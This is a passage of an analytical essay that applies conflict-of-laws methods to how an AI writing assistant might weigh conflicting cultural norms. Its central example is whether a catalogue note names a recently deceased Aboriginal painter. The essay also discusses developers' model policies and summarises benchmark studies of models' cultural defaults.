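Another rule is to minimise the worst harm to any reader. If at least one member and one other person may read the note, the worst harms are 50, 10 and 2, so this rule favours the substitute whatever the share. It is attractive when nobody can estimate *p*. But it ignores how many readers are affected, and would impose a harm of 2 on each of ten million readers to spare a single reader a harm of 10.

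Both rules assume someone can compare harms across communities. A member of the mourning community could perhaps say that seeing the name without warning is five times as bad as seeing it after a notice. A collector could say that a substitute annoys her ten times as much as a notice does. Neither statement shows how the member's distress compares with the collector's annoyance, and the calculation depends on that comparison.

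Suppose 3% of the readers are members. With the costs above, the notice is best. If the members' costs are ten times higher, the substitute is best, and if they are ten times lower, the plain name is best. The choice under the worst-cost rule also depends on these estimates. If the members' costs are ten times lower, the worst costs become 5, 1 and 2, and the notice is best under that rule.

The developer would probably choose the scale, and so could decide the result while appearing only to do arithmetic. The table also assigns the same harm to every member, although a sister who wants the name in print would be hurt by the substitute. But some conclusions hold on any scale. If no member will read the text, as at the collectors' dinner, the plain name does the least harm. If only members will read it and they all observe the custom, the substitute does the least harm.

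### The practical options

Asking "Who will read this?" works best when the user knows the readers. The user can answer in a few seconds, and the answer can make the rest of the calculation unnecessary. When nobody knows the readers yet, the assistant can still ask what the text might be used for. For the catalogue, the user could truthfully answer "everyone", but it would be more useful to ask whether the painter's relatives are likely to see it.

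Writing for the most likely reader is quick and does little harm when a wrong guess has minor consequences, but it is a poor method when a few unlikely readers would be badly hurt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that members will make up 0.1% of the catalogue's readers, and a 10% chance that they will make up 10% because a community newsletter links to it. The most likely share, 0.1%, favours the plain name. But expected harm depends on the average share, which is about 1.1% and favours the notice.

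Writing for the most affected readers is sensible when the harm to them is serious and avoiding it burdens others little. As a general policy, it would let the most sensitive possible reader determine how every text is written. It also fits editing poorly, and most of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues counted concerned the user's own text. If the curator pastes in a draft containing the painter's name and asks for better grammar, the assistant should not silently remove the name, but it can correct the grammar and tell her about the custom.

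A notice is a reasonable compromise in the middle of the range, but only if readers see it in time. A warning at the top of the page is useless if the name is in the page's title. Someone who quotes one sentence will also copy the name without the warning, whereas a substitute usually survives copying because it is part of the sentence. If half of all readers meet the text without its notice, the notice is still better than the plain name above 0.5%, but the substitute becomes better than the notice at about 6% instead of 15%.

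The assistant can also supply two versions and explain who might object to each, so that the publisher can choose once she knows where the text will appear. This works only if she reads the explanation. Sakai and colleagues suggest that writing tools could flag a mismatch of style or add friction before the user accepts a draft, but they tested neither idea, and their participants kept most of what they were given. If a program publishes the text automatically, there may be nobody to make the choice.

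If the curator can't reach the family before her deadline, she could publish with the substitute and add the name once they agree or the mourning period ends. Removing the name after publication would not remove it from the copies that readers and other systems have already made.

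## Dividing a response by issue and weighing each community's claim

A rule with a single connecting factor assigns the whole response to one community. Under such a rule, either the curator's norms would determine what the painter's relatives have to see, or the family's norms would determine how the assistant spells "colour". Courts can avoid such results by *issue-splitting* (dépeçage), choosing a law separately for each issue. When several laws have a serious claim to the same issue, courts weigh those claims.

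### Five issues in one note

The American Law Institute's 2022 draft of the Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws illustrates issue-splitting with a version of the Babcock case. The law of the state where the crash happened determines whether the driver was careless, because that state wants safe driving on its roads. The law of the state where the driver and passenger both live determines whether the passenger may sue.

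The catalogue note contains at least five issues:

| Issue | Example | Whose norms | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Whether to print the painter's name | Disputed | The family and the curator both have a serious claim |
| Form of praise | "A master" or "a respected painter" | The catalogue's readers | Praise works only if readers take it as praise |
| Spelling and register | "Colour" or "color" | The curator's | She is responsible for the catalogue's style, and it affects others little |
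| Legal exposure | Whether she may reproduce the portrait | None: this is a question of law | Courts will choose the law, whatever norms the assistant follows |
| Factual accuracy | The date of death | None: this is a question of fact | A date is right or wrong everywhere |

These categories have exceptions. The family has a better claim than the curator to decide how to spell their community's name. Praise can also raise a question of fact. If the note credits the painter with inventing a design that the community regards as inherited, relatives may object that this is untrue as well as disrespectful. Communities that agree on the facts of a death may also disagree about whether to mention its cause. OpenAI's separation of tone from facts does not cover that disagreement, because the communities disagree about which facts to leave out.

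Splitting the note narrows the main dispute to naming. Knop and colleagues see another advantage in that a judge deciding a small question does not need to fully understand the foreign culture. Likewise, the assistant needs to know what the family expects about the name, but not everything the community believes about death.

### What kind of issue is naming?

The result depends on how the assistant characterises the naming issue.

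If naming the painter is a matter of mourning, the obvious connecting factor is the community of the bereaved, so the family decides. If it is a matter of artistic credit, the assistant would follow the conventions of the art world in which the painter exhibited, which favour printing the name because an anonymous note gives the artist no credit. If it is a matter of journalism, the assistant might follow the press standards of the place of publication or the place of death. Under Australian broadcasting guidance, the curator would wait for the family, while the press elsewhere might name the painter at once.

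Legal realists called characterisation an "escape device", because a judge who disliked a result could reclassify the issue to avoid it. Knop and colleagues note that European lawyers usually classify an issue by its function and do not look for its true nature. This is of limited help with the painter's name, because two norms with different functions apply to it. The custom of avoiding the name presumably protects the bereaved, while the convention of printing it gives artists credit. The issue can therefore be correctly classified as one of mourning or one of artistic credit.

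### Combinations that no community would accept

Rules from different communities can also combine badly. In another of the institute's examples, state X makes people pay for a certain kind of injury even if they were careful, but caps the damages. State Y requires proof of carelessness and has no cap. Amelia and Bernard both live in Y, and she injures him in X despite being careful. If the court took its liability rule from X and its damages rule from Y, Amelia could owe unlimited damages for a careful act, which neither state's law would impose on its own. The drafters would have the court treat one issue as primary and use the same state's law for both.

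The catalogue could go wrong in the same way if the assistant followed the family's norms on the name and art publishing's norms on the portrait. The curator would publish an anonymous note beside a photograph of the painter. Collectors would not learn the name, and relatives in a community that restricts both names and images would still see the face. Both restrictions serve the same purpose, so the assistant should treat the name and the portrait as one issue.

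The drafters' limit would not prevent every bad combination. Suppose the family allows the name if a warning comes first, but the assistant treats the warning as a matter of page layout and follows the catalogue's house style, which has no warnings, so the note prints the name without a warning. The family never agreed to this, but the curator's own convention permits it, and the drafters generally accept a combination if its result can plausibly reflect the policy of one of the states involved. A developer would need a stricter rule that requires an assistant relying on a community's permission to meet that community's conditions too.

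### Scope and priority

A court has nothing to weigh unless the laws conflict. The draft Restatement (Third) therefore divides the analysis into two steps:

1. *Scope*: the court identifies the states whose laws cover the facts.
2. *Priority*: if those laws would produce different outcomes on an issue, the court decides which one prevails.

The American Law Institute's drafters hold that the state that made a law decides its scope, while the court hearing a case decides which state's law takes priority. In one example, state X makes a car's owner liable for a borrower's careless driving if the car was "used or operated in this state", and the borrower has an accident in state Y. If X's highest court has interpreted those words as covering only accidents in X, a court in Y must accept that interpretation, and there is no conflict. But if X declared that its law prevails over other states'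 laws, courts elsewhere would not have to follow that declaration.

For naming, the scope question is whether the mourning custom covers a catalogue that a stranger publishes from Singapore. The family is in the best position to answer. If they say the custom restricts only relatives and people speaking in their presence, it does not conflict with the curator's wish, and the assistant can print the name. If they say it covers all publications, both norms apply to the note, and the assistant has to decide which norm takes priority. By the drafters' reasoning, neither the family nor the curator can settle this just by declaring that their own norm prevails.

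When a state has not specified the scope of its law, the drafters allow a court to presume a broad one. They think mistakes will usually be harmless, because the rules on priority will not favour a state with only a marginal interest. An assistant has less reason to presume this, because if its method for deciding priority is unreliable, reading every community's norms broadly will create conflicts it cannot resolve well.

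The *Restatement of the Law Third, Conflict of Laws* is unfinished, and the drafters presented this text to the American Law Institute's 2022 annual meeting as subject to change. According to the institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026), members approved Tentative Draft No. 6, which covers trusts, contracts, agency and business organisations, on 18 May 2026. The institute's project page lists earlier approvals in 2023 and 2025, and advisers are due to meet again on 5 November 2026.

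The drafters based their priority rules on how courts have resolved conflicts in particular types of cases. Nobody has a comparable body of decisions about mourning customs, so an assistant would have to fall back on the more general tests that courts use.

### Closest connection

To find the state with the most significant relationship to an issue, courts following the Restatement (Second) use different lists of contacts for torts and contracts:

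- For torts, the contacts are the place of the injury, the place of the conduct, the parties' homes and the place where any relationship between them was centred.
- For contracts that do not specify a law, they are the places where the parties made, negotiated and were to perform the contract, the location of its subject matter and the parties' homes.

The tort list fits the naming issue if a relative's distress counts as the injury. The relative would probably read the note in or near the painter's community, where the family also lives. The curator lives in Singapore and publishes from there. She and the family have never dealt with each other, so they have no relationship to locate. The contacts therefore split evenly, two each, between the painter's community and Singapore, which has no norm on naming.

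The contract list fits the arrangement between the curator and the AI company. Most of that arrangement's contacts are in Singapore or the United States, and the family's home does not count because the family is not a party to it. Neither list includes the curator's British upbringing, even though that upbringing is why she wants to print the name.

Courts also consider more general factors, but these have no fixed weights, so careful people can reach different results. Someone who gives most weight to where the harm occurs would leave out the painter's name, while someone who gives most weight to where the conduct occurs would choose Singapore and then need another rule.

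### False conflicts

Under Currie's interest analysis, the choice between communities' norms depends on the purpose of each norm. If only one community's purpose is at stake, there is a "false conflict" and that community's norm applies.

Suppose the mourning custom is meant to spare relatives from encountering the painter's name, and the naming convention is meant to give artists public credit. No relatives will be at the collectors' dinner, so only credit is at stake and the curator can use the name. A memorial leaflet for the relatives doesn't involve public credit, so it should omit the name. The online catalogue affects both purposes, which makes it a *true conflict*.

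These results would change if the custom had another purpose. If people avoid the name out of respect for the dead person, using it at the dinner defeats that purpose even if no relative is there. The family could explain the custom's purpose, but an assistant that has not heard from them would have to guess.

Currie originally told courts to apply their own law in a true conflict. An assistant that did the same would follow the developer's norms. The Supreme Court of California recounts in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976) that he later suggested a court first consider whether a "more moderate and restrained" reading of its own policy would avoid the conflict. A developer that wants readers to have the facts could decide that readers need the painter's name eventually, but not during mourning. A developer that instead narrowed the family's custom to suit itself, for example by assuming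 that a warning would satisfy it, would not be following Currie's suggestion, which concerned the court's own policy.

### Comparative impairment

The American law professor William Baxter rejected Currie's default for true conflicts in a 1963 article, as Passler explains in *Comparative Impairment* (1991). Baxter distinguished two objectives behind a state's law. The *internal objective* is the policy the state wants to achieve at home by resolving private disputes in a certain way. The *external objective* is to have courts elsewhere apply that solution in cases that affect the state's interests. In a true conflict, one state's external objective has to give way. Baxter held that this should be the state whose internal objective would suffer least if courts did not apply its law in cases of that kind.

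The California court adopted this test in *Bernhard*. Richard Bernhard, a motorcyclist, sued Harrah's, a Nevada casino company that advertised for customers in California. He claimed that one night in July 1971 its staff kept serving two Californians, Fern and Philip Myers, after they were obviously drunk. On the way home, Fern Myers drifted across the centre line of a California road and hit Bernhard. California held tavern keepers liable for such injuries, but Nevada did not.

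The Supreme Court of California found that California could not protect people on its roads if its rule exempted out-of-state casinos that sought its residents' business. Nevada would lose less because it already made serving drunk customers a crime, so the duty would not be entirely new to Harrah's. A casino could also foresee the extra cost and insure against it. The court therefore applied California law. It stressed that it was comparing how far each state's policy should extend, not judging which policy was better.

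To apply the test to naming, suppose that the mourning custom covers outsiders' publications and lasts several months, and that the curator can edit the catalogue at any time. If outsiders always printed the names of the recently dead, relatives would come across them during the mourning period, and nobody could undo that. If outsiders always waited, artists would receive public credit a few months late. The mourning custom would be harmed more, so the test supports leaving out the name for now.

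The same rule should apply to the portrait. The note could say that the artist died in September 2026 and that the catalogue is withholding the name and portrait out of respect for the family. It could still give the paintings' titles, praise them in terms readers would recognise, and use the curator's spelling. She could add the name and portrait once the family agrees.

Other facts could change the result. Omitting the name from a printed catalogue would leave the artist uncredited in every copy. If the family says that a warning protects relatives almost as well as an omission, printing the name after a warning would do the custom little harm. The curator's advertising matters too, as the casino's did. She has a weaker case for printing the name if she promotes the catalogue in the painter's home region than if a relative finds it by chance.

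Baxter's test partly avoids having to compare distress and annoyance on a common scale, because it measures each loss against the purpose of the norm it affects. Delaying the name by a few months defeats little of the purpose of artistic credit, while printing it now could defeat most of the purpose of the mourning custom. But the conclusion still depends on assuming that losing most of one purpose is worse than losing a little of the other. A collector who cares much more about artistic credit than about mourning could reject that assumption.

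Baxter also thought it unsound for state courts to decide when their own state's policies should give way, because they help to make and carry out those policies. He wanted federal courts to decide, but California adopted his test without this safeguard. An AI developer is in a similar position to a state court, because its own standard may be one of the competing norms.

### Where careful deciders could differ

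| Method | What the decider needs to know | Where two careful deciders could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-splitting | The separate issues and a choice rule for each | Whether naming concerns mourning, credit or journalism, and which issues belong together |
| Scope, then priority | Whom each norm covers and a rule for deciding between them | How far an unclear norm extends |
| Closest connection | Each community's contacts with the issue | How much weight each contact deserves |
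| Interest analysis | What each norm is for | Whether the case engages that purpose |
| Comparative impairment | How much each purpose would suffer in similar cases | Which cases are similar and how to compare the losses |

Two California courts disagreed in this way in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler*. The case involved an Oklahoma statute that sets a time limit on claims against people who design or build improvements to property. The Court of Appeal concluded that Oklahoma's interest was largely limited to companies with headquarters there, and that California's interests would suffer more if California law did not apply. The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in 2010.

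Some critics think judges use this freedom to choose the law they prefer. Kanowitz (1978), in *Comparative Impairment and Better Law*, argued that comparative impairment is so easy to manipulate that it is hard to distinguish from a search for the better law. According to Passler, Kanowitz saw such a search in *Offshore Rental*, a 1978 California decision. A Californian company had sued an oil company over the loss of a key employee, whom the oil company's staff had injured in Louisiana. Louisiana law gave employers no such claim, but the court assumed that California law did.

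The court considered whether either law was archaic, out of line with other states' laws or rarely enforced. It described California's statute as "unusual and outmoded" and applied Louisiana law. The legal scholar Herma Hill Kay objected that Baxter had meant his test to avoid such judgments. The same factors could count against a minority's mourning custom. The family may be strongly committed to the custom even if most of the catalogue's readers have never heard of it.

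*Multistate Justice* goes further, claiming that every modern method includes a judgment about which law is better, under another name. It recommends making that judgment openly and justifying it in a way that all the parties could accept.

A defender of weighing can reply that written reasons are open to challenge, and *Offshore Rental* supports this. The judges had stated their assumption about California law, and in 1985 the same court examined it and concluded that the statute gave corporate employers no such claim. The two laws had therefore not conflicted, and the company would have lost under either.

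An assistant could tell the curator that it left out the name because relatives may read the catalogue during mourning, she can edit the text later, and she has not heard from the family. She could then correct it, for instance by pointing out that the catalogue goes to print tomorrow. An instruction to "respect the culture" gives her nothing that specific to dispute. But the relatives can't challenge these reasons unless she passes them on, and even she can't tell whether the assistant used them to reach its decision or produced them afterwards.

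## The developer's own standard as default and as limit

An AI assistant needs a default standard when nobody mentions another community's norm or when the communities' claims are equally strong. A court in that position falls back on forum law, the law of its own country or state. Forum law also limits how far a court will follow another system's rules. For an AI assistant, the forum is usually the developer, whose policies can serve as both the default and the limit.

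### How courts use their own law

English judges apply English law by default if neither party argues that another law governs, even when the case concerns an accident abroad. In Lady Brownlie's case, the UK Supreme Court distinguished this default from the *presumption of similarity*, which matters when a party relies on foreign law but has not fully proved its content. The court may then infer that the foreign law resembles English law on the point in dispute. Unlike the default, the presumption involves a belief about the foreign law, in this case Egypt's, so it is reasonable only where a resemblance is likely. Many legal systems make careless drivers pay for the harm they cause, but few will share the details of a particular English statute.

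If the curator mentions no custom and the assistant names the painter because that is the company's usual practice, it is using a default. If it assumes the painter's family would want the name in print because most American families would, it is presuming similarity, and the presumption is weak in this case. The second mistake is harder to notice because the note appears to take the family's wishes into account.

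The *public policy exception* is deliberately narrow. Rome II lets a court refuse a foreign rule only if applying it would be "manifestly incompatible" with the forum's public policy, so a difference between two countries' laws is not enough. Judges also tend to consider the result in the case rather than the rule in the abstract. A country that bans polygamy will not conduct a polygamous wedding, but its courts may let a widow inherit from a husband who lawfully married two women abroad. Some courts tolerate more when a case has little connection with their own country. A court that rejects one foreign rule need not reject the rest of that country's law. The House of Lords disregarded Iraq's decree about the Kuwaiti aircraft but still used the rest of Iraqi law.

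### OpenAI's defaults and limits

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules for its models into hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. A default is the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. One of OpenAI's reasons for writing such rules down is that an assistant rarely has information about the user's full situation or what will happen to its text.

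Some defaults give way more easily than others, much as countries differ in how readily their courts turn to foreign law.

| Rule in the Model Spec | What overrides it | Rough counterpart in court |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline-level defaults, such as tone | An instruction, or just the context | Forum law in Germany, where judges apply foreign law without being asked |
| User-level defaults, such as objectivity | Only an explicit instruction | Forum law in England, where a party has to raise foreign law |
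| Root-level rules, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons | Nothing that a user or developer writes | The public policy exception |

A default can express one community's values even though users can change it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should help a user plan a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification. Someone from a community that considers selling tobacco shameful might expect the model to at least comment on the ethics.

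Governments have been asking OpenAI for national versions of its models, and its February 2026 statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* sets limits on them. Certain "red lines" apply to every deployment, including those with governments. For example, the company will not allow its models to enable persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance, or to undermine people's participation in civic life.

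Other commitments cover only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. One is that localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

According to the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, localisation should never override the principles above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Outside the red lines, the developer's principle therefore gives way to a foreign state's law, although the user learns that something is missing. This reverses the public policy exception, under which a court puts its own state's principles ahead of foreign law. A government can thus obtain an omission by passing a statute, but a community that has only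 an informal norm, such as not naming the recently dead, cannot obtain one through localisation if the omission would change the substance of the facts.

The red lines would not help the painter's family either. The one on privacy protects individuals "in their interactions with AI", and the relatives have had none. They depend on the curator, who can ask for a note that leaves out the name.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

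OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the Model Spec's five values is care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also added a default on following relevant social norms.

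"Those affected" could include the painter's relatives, which is an improvement on a ranking that covers only people who give instructions. But a model can follow the relevant norms only if it can work out which community's norms those are, and the curator and the family would disagree about that.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because style should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. OpenAI is stricter about objectivity. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In effect, the user's background is now a connecting factor for style but not for facts.

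In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the main limits have probably survived. He mainly complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between two communities' mourning customs would be one such case. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

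CNA likens the update to the constitution that the rival company Anthropic uses to guide its model, Claude. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, covering, for instance, weapons capable of mass casualties. Beyond these, it relies more on judgment. Anthropic asks Claude, where feasible, to act in ways that people from a wide variety of traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, to take seriously those who would object, and to be wary of making the world more uniform.

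People can object without being users, so this standard includes the painter's family, who have no place in OpenAI's chain of command. It would favour a version acceptable to both sides, such as one that uses a substitute name during the mourning period. But if the curator and the family each find the other's version unacceptable, a test of broad acceptability rules out both notes.

### The reported version for the United Arab Emirates

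A project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may test OpenAI's limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* summarises a report by the news outlet Semafor that OpenAI is working on a custom ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. G42's leader, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

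Some details are better supported than others. The two companies have been partners since October 2023. Semafor reported that the custom version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. The most serious claim is that the UAE wants the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on one unnamed source and does not establish what OpenAI has agreed to. In its February statement, OpenAI named a pilot for students in Estonia and mentioned exploring others, but did not name the UAE. The Decoder describes work in progress rather than a launch, so the project's current status is unclear.

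If the report is right, OpenAI's rules would treat the features differently. The rules allow a change of language, such as a local dialect. They also allow restrictions that Emirati law requires, provided users see a notice. A political line that no law requires would change the balance of the facts, which OpenAI has ruled out for its own consumer products.

Which rules apply would then depend on who offers the chatbot. OpenAI's commitments on balance and disclosure apply if the chatbot is an OpenAI product. They may not apply if G42 offers its own product built on OpenAI's model, because the October 2025 Model Spec only encourages outside developers to follow them. In that case, only the red lines would clearly apply. A court could hardly call steady praise for a government neutral, but such praise might not cross any red line.

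### Which answers models choose by default

A developer's policies describe the defaults it intends, but a model's actual defaults can differ. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about work, family, education and other parts of life. A typical subject would be how a family should share its responsibilities. Each dilemma came with a one-sentence answer for each of ten groups of countries in GLOBE, a study of 62 societies. The answers had no cultural labels, and their order varied. The model had to choose one and justify it.

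The models chose the Nordic answer in 20.2% of cases on average. A model choosing at random would pick each group's answer 10% of the time, and with this many dilemmas, chance would rarely move a share outside 8.7% to 11.3%. The Nordic answer was the most popular for all 17 models and in all seven subject areas. Its share ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The Germanic answer came second at 12.4%. The answers for Eastern Europe (5.6%) and for the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) came last.

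Rahman and Salam describe these preferences as Western-centric. The Nordic result supports that, but the others do so only weakly. The Germanic share is barely above chance, and the models chose the answer for sub-Saharan Africa (11.5%) slightly more often than the one for English-speaking countries (11.3%). They also chose the Nordic answer only about one time in five.

Models from the same developer tended to have more similar preferences than models from the same country. This supports treating the developer, rather than its home country, as the forum.

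The test doesn't show why models prefer the Nordic answers. OpenAI's o3 model wrote all the answers from GLOBE's scores for each group, so they reflect o3's idea of Nordic or Middle Eastern advice. If o3 wrote more sensible or agreeable sentences for the Nordic group, other models might choose them for that reason. One person checked that every answer was reasonable for its group, but is unlikely to be an expert on all ten regions. The test was also entirely in English.

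No people took the test, so the 20.2% shows that models lean in one direction, but not whether this default is a bad one or which users it fails. GLOBE's Nordic group consists of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which have about 0.3% of the world's population, so a default of following Nordic norms would be hard to justify by population. But if people in Cairo and Manila also often preferred the sentences that o3 labelled Nordic, the same choices would suit many users.

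The results may also not hold for current assistants. Rahman and Salam left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. In the later comparison, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 all responded strongly to a stated country, which suggests that newer models will depart from their defaults when a user gives them a reason. But the comparison did not make them choose between conflicting cultural answers, so it cannot show whether the Nordic preference has persisted.

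### Who sets the floor

A wrong default does limited harm if someone can override it. A limit, or *floor*, is more controversial because nobody can.

The argument for a floor is that choice rules select a community but do not protect anyone from that community. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to stop his adult daughter from leaving the house, and his neighbours, his religious leaders and his country's courts all think he is entitled to do so. Every connecting factor (the user, the place of deployment, the subject's community and the likely readers) leads to the same norm. The daughter may reject that norm, but she is not in the conversation. Only a standard from outside the community gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

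The argument against a floor is that whoever writes it turns one community's values into the limit for everyone else. OpenAI is sensitive to this and says it does not train its models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company also adjudicates morality when it decides which rules nobody may override. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and the company collects public feedback, but staff from its own departments approve the final text.

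This worry is more serious for a developer than for a court. When an English court refuses to apply a foreign rule, the rule still applies in the country that made it, and perhaps in other countries' courts. A developer's refusal applies wherever people use its model, including countries with no connection to the developer's own. Users can switch to another company's assistant, but this helps less if the leading companies adopt similar minimum standards.

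Some floors, however, are more intrusive than others. A ban on helping with genocide leaves almost every cultural practice alone. A requirement that the facts be balanced affects far more responses, and its meaning depends on a reference group. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Even if the evidence is the same everywhere, acceptance varies, and a view that few people hold worldwide may be the ordinary one in Tehran or Texas. OpenAI's standard of balance therefore cannot limit the choice between communities until someone has chosen whose acceptance counts. For this reason, the best case for a floor supports one with few requirements.

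### Human rights as a neutral floor

One proposal is that the developer should base its minimum standard on international human rights instead of writing its own. OpenAI already does this in part. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should describe different cultural perspectives on most moral questions without taking a side, but should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. The spec is more cautious about other practices. In an example about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved answer mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds, but also explains why communities value the councils. The rejected answer says modern courts should probably replace them.

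Human rights have a better claim to neutrality than a company's own values. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Its drafters included people from China, Lebanon and Chile as well as Western countries, and states with very different religions and political systems have since signed treaties based on it.

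Critics questioned this neutrality from the start. In a statement drafted for the American Anthropological Association in 1947, Herskovits asked how the declaration could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The former colonies voluntarily joined many of the later treaties, which answers part of this objection. But some governments joined with reservations, rejecting, for example, provisions on women's equality that conflict with religious law. Governments also do not always speak for the people they rule, and a dissident may care more about these rights than her government does.

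A human rights floor can also be too general to settle a dispute. In the catalogue case, the curator can appeal to freedom of expression, the painter's admirers to an artist's right to protection of the moral interests in their work, and the family to respect for family life. The community can appeal to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which recognises a right to control cultural heritage. A developer would have to weigh these rights against one another, and its own values could easily influence the result.

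Human rights courts themselves often defer to local standards on such questions. Where European countries disagree, the European Court of Human Rights gives each state some room to judge for itself, called a *margin of appreciation*. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria* (1994), it upheld Austria's seizure of a satirical film that would have offended Catholics in Tyrol, partly because most Tyroleans were Catholic. The same film could be lawful elsewhere in Europe without either country violating the Convention. This approach works because the court can leave the decision to a particular state. An assistant writing for readers in many countries would still have to decide whose standards to use.

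Human rights are therefore most useful to a developer as a narrow minimum standard. Almost every government formally rejects slavery, torture and genocide, so refusing to assist with them does not impose one culture's view on the rest. Beyond these prohibitions, informed people disagree about what human rights require, and a developer that treats its own judgment as a universal limit goes further than most courts do when they invoke public policy. Neither naming the painter nor withholding the name comes close to violating these prohibitions, so the curator's assistant could write either note.

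## Finding out what the chosen community's norm requires

If a choice rule selects the painter's community, the assistant still has to find out what that community expects of a catalogue note. Similarly, an English court that has chosen Egyptian law has to find out what Egyptian law provides, a step lawyers call *proof of foreign law*.

### How courts prove foreign law

Wheeler (2022), in *Proof of Foreign Law after Brownlie*, explains that English courts have long treated foreign law as a question of fact. A party who relies on it must plead it in the written case and then prove it, traditionally through an expert witness. In 1844 Lord Brougham justified this by saying that a judge "has not organs to know and to deal with the text" of a foreign law and so needs a lawyer who can interpret it. Lord Leggatt questioned that view in Lady Brownlie's case. Judges in many US courts can now research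 foreign law themselves, although Knop and colleagues describe the judges' findings as having the ambiguous status of "quasi-fact". The American judge Richard Posner has argued that judges are experts on law and that published books and articles are more neutral sources than the parties' witnesses.

Courts have good reason to treat foreign law as close to fact, even if judges can read it. An English court's ruling on English law becomes part of that law, but its ruling on Egyptian law doesn't change Egyptian law and is simply right or wrong about it. An article on the *inference of similarity* likewise treats interpreting foreign law as predicting how the foreign courts would rule.

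Courts often fall short of this standard. Each party usually calls an expert whose account favours its side, and the judge may know too little to see what both have left out. Suppose one expert says that name-only shareholders in Japan never control their shares, and the other says that they always do, when in fact Japanese courts consider who paid for them. A judge who chooses a position between the two will apply a rule that no Japanese court would recognise. Knop and colleagues call the result "virtual law". In one case, Posner remarked that Japanese law almost certainly applied, but that even the lawyers, who represented Japanese firms, knew little about it.

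An assistant has the same task when it reports a community's norm, and usually its only expert is a language model.

### What models know about everyday norms

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates with survey ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

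The models made societies look too similar. On average, their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did.

They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Their estimates had an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match. Correcting for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

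The models were most accurate about kissing and flirting, and did badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about vulgarity than about everyday manners, so models have more to learn from. If that is right, models may be more accurate about a mourning custom that broadcasters and government agencies describe in detail than about a community's table manners, though the study did not test this.

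Algeria and Saudi Arabia were useful to compare because participants in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between the two countries' ratings, whether the researchers prompted them in English or Arabic. An assistant might find it at least as hard to distinguish two Aboriginal communities that outsiders describe with the same word.

When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States ranked second. However, these answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The models seem to default to their own picture of American norms, which is partly wrong.

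The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not representative and about 70% of participants were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The researchers also could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to draw it out. Newer models may do better.

### Supplying a country, a value or a norm

If a model knows too little about a norm, the user or a search engine can supply the missing information. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) measured how such information changes a model's advice, using 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries written from norms in the Cultural Atlas, a guide on SBS's website. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, the host should open it later.

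Three models advised the people in these scenarios, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm. The judges agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The table shows how often the advice matched.

| Information added to the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
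| Documented norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and documented norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and a false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

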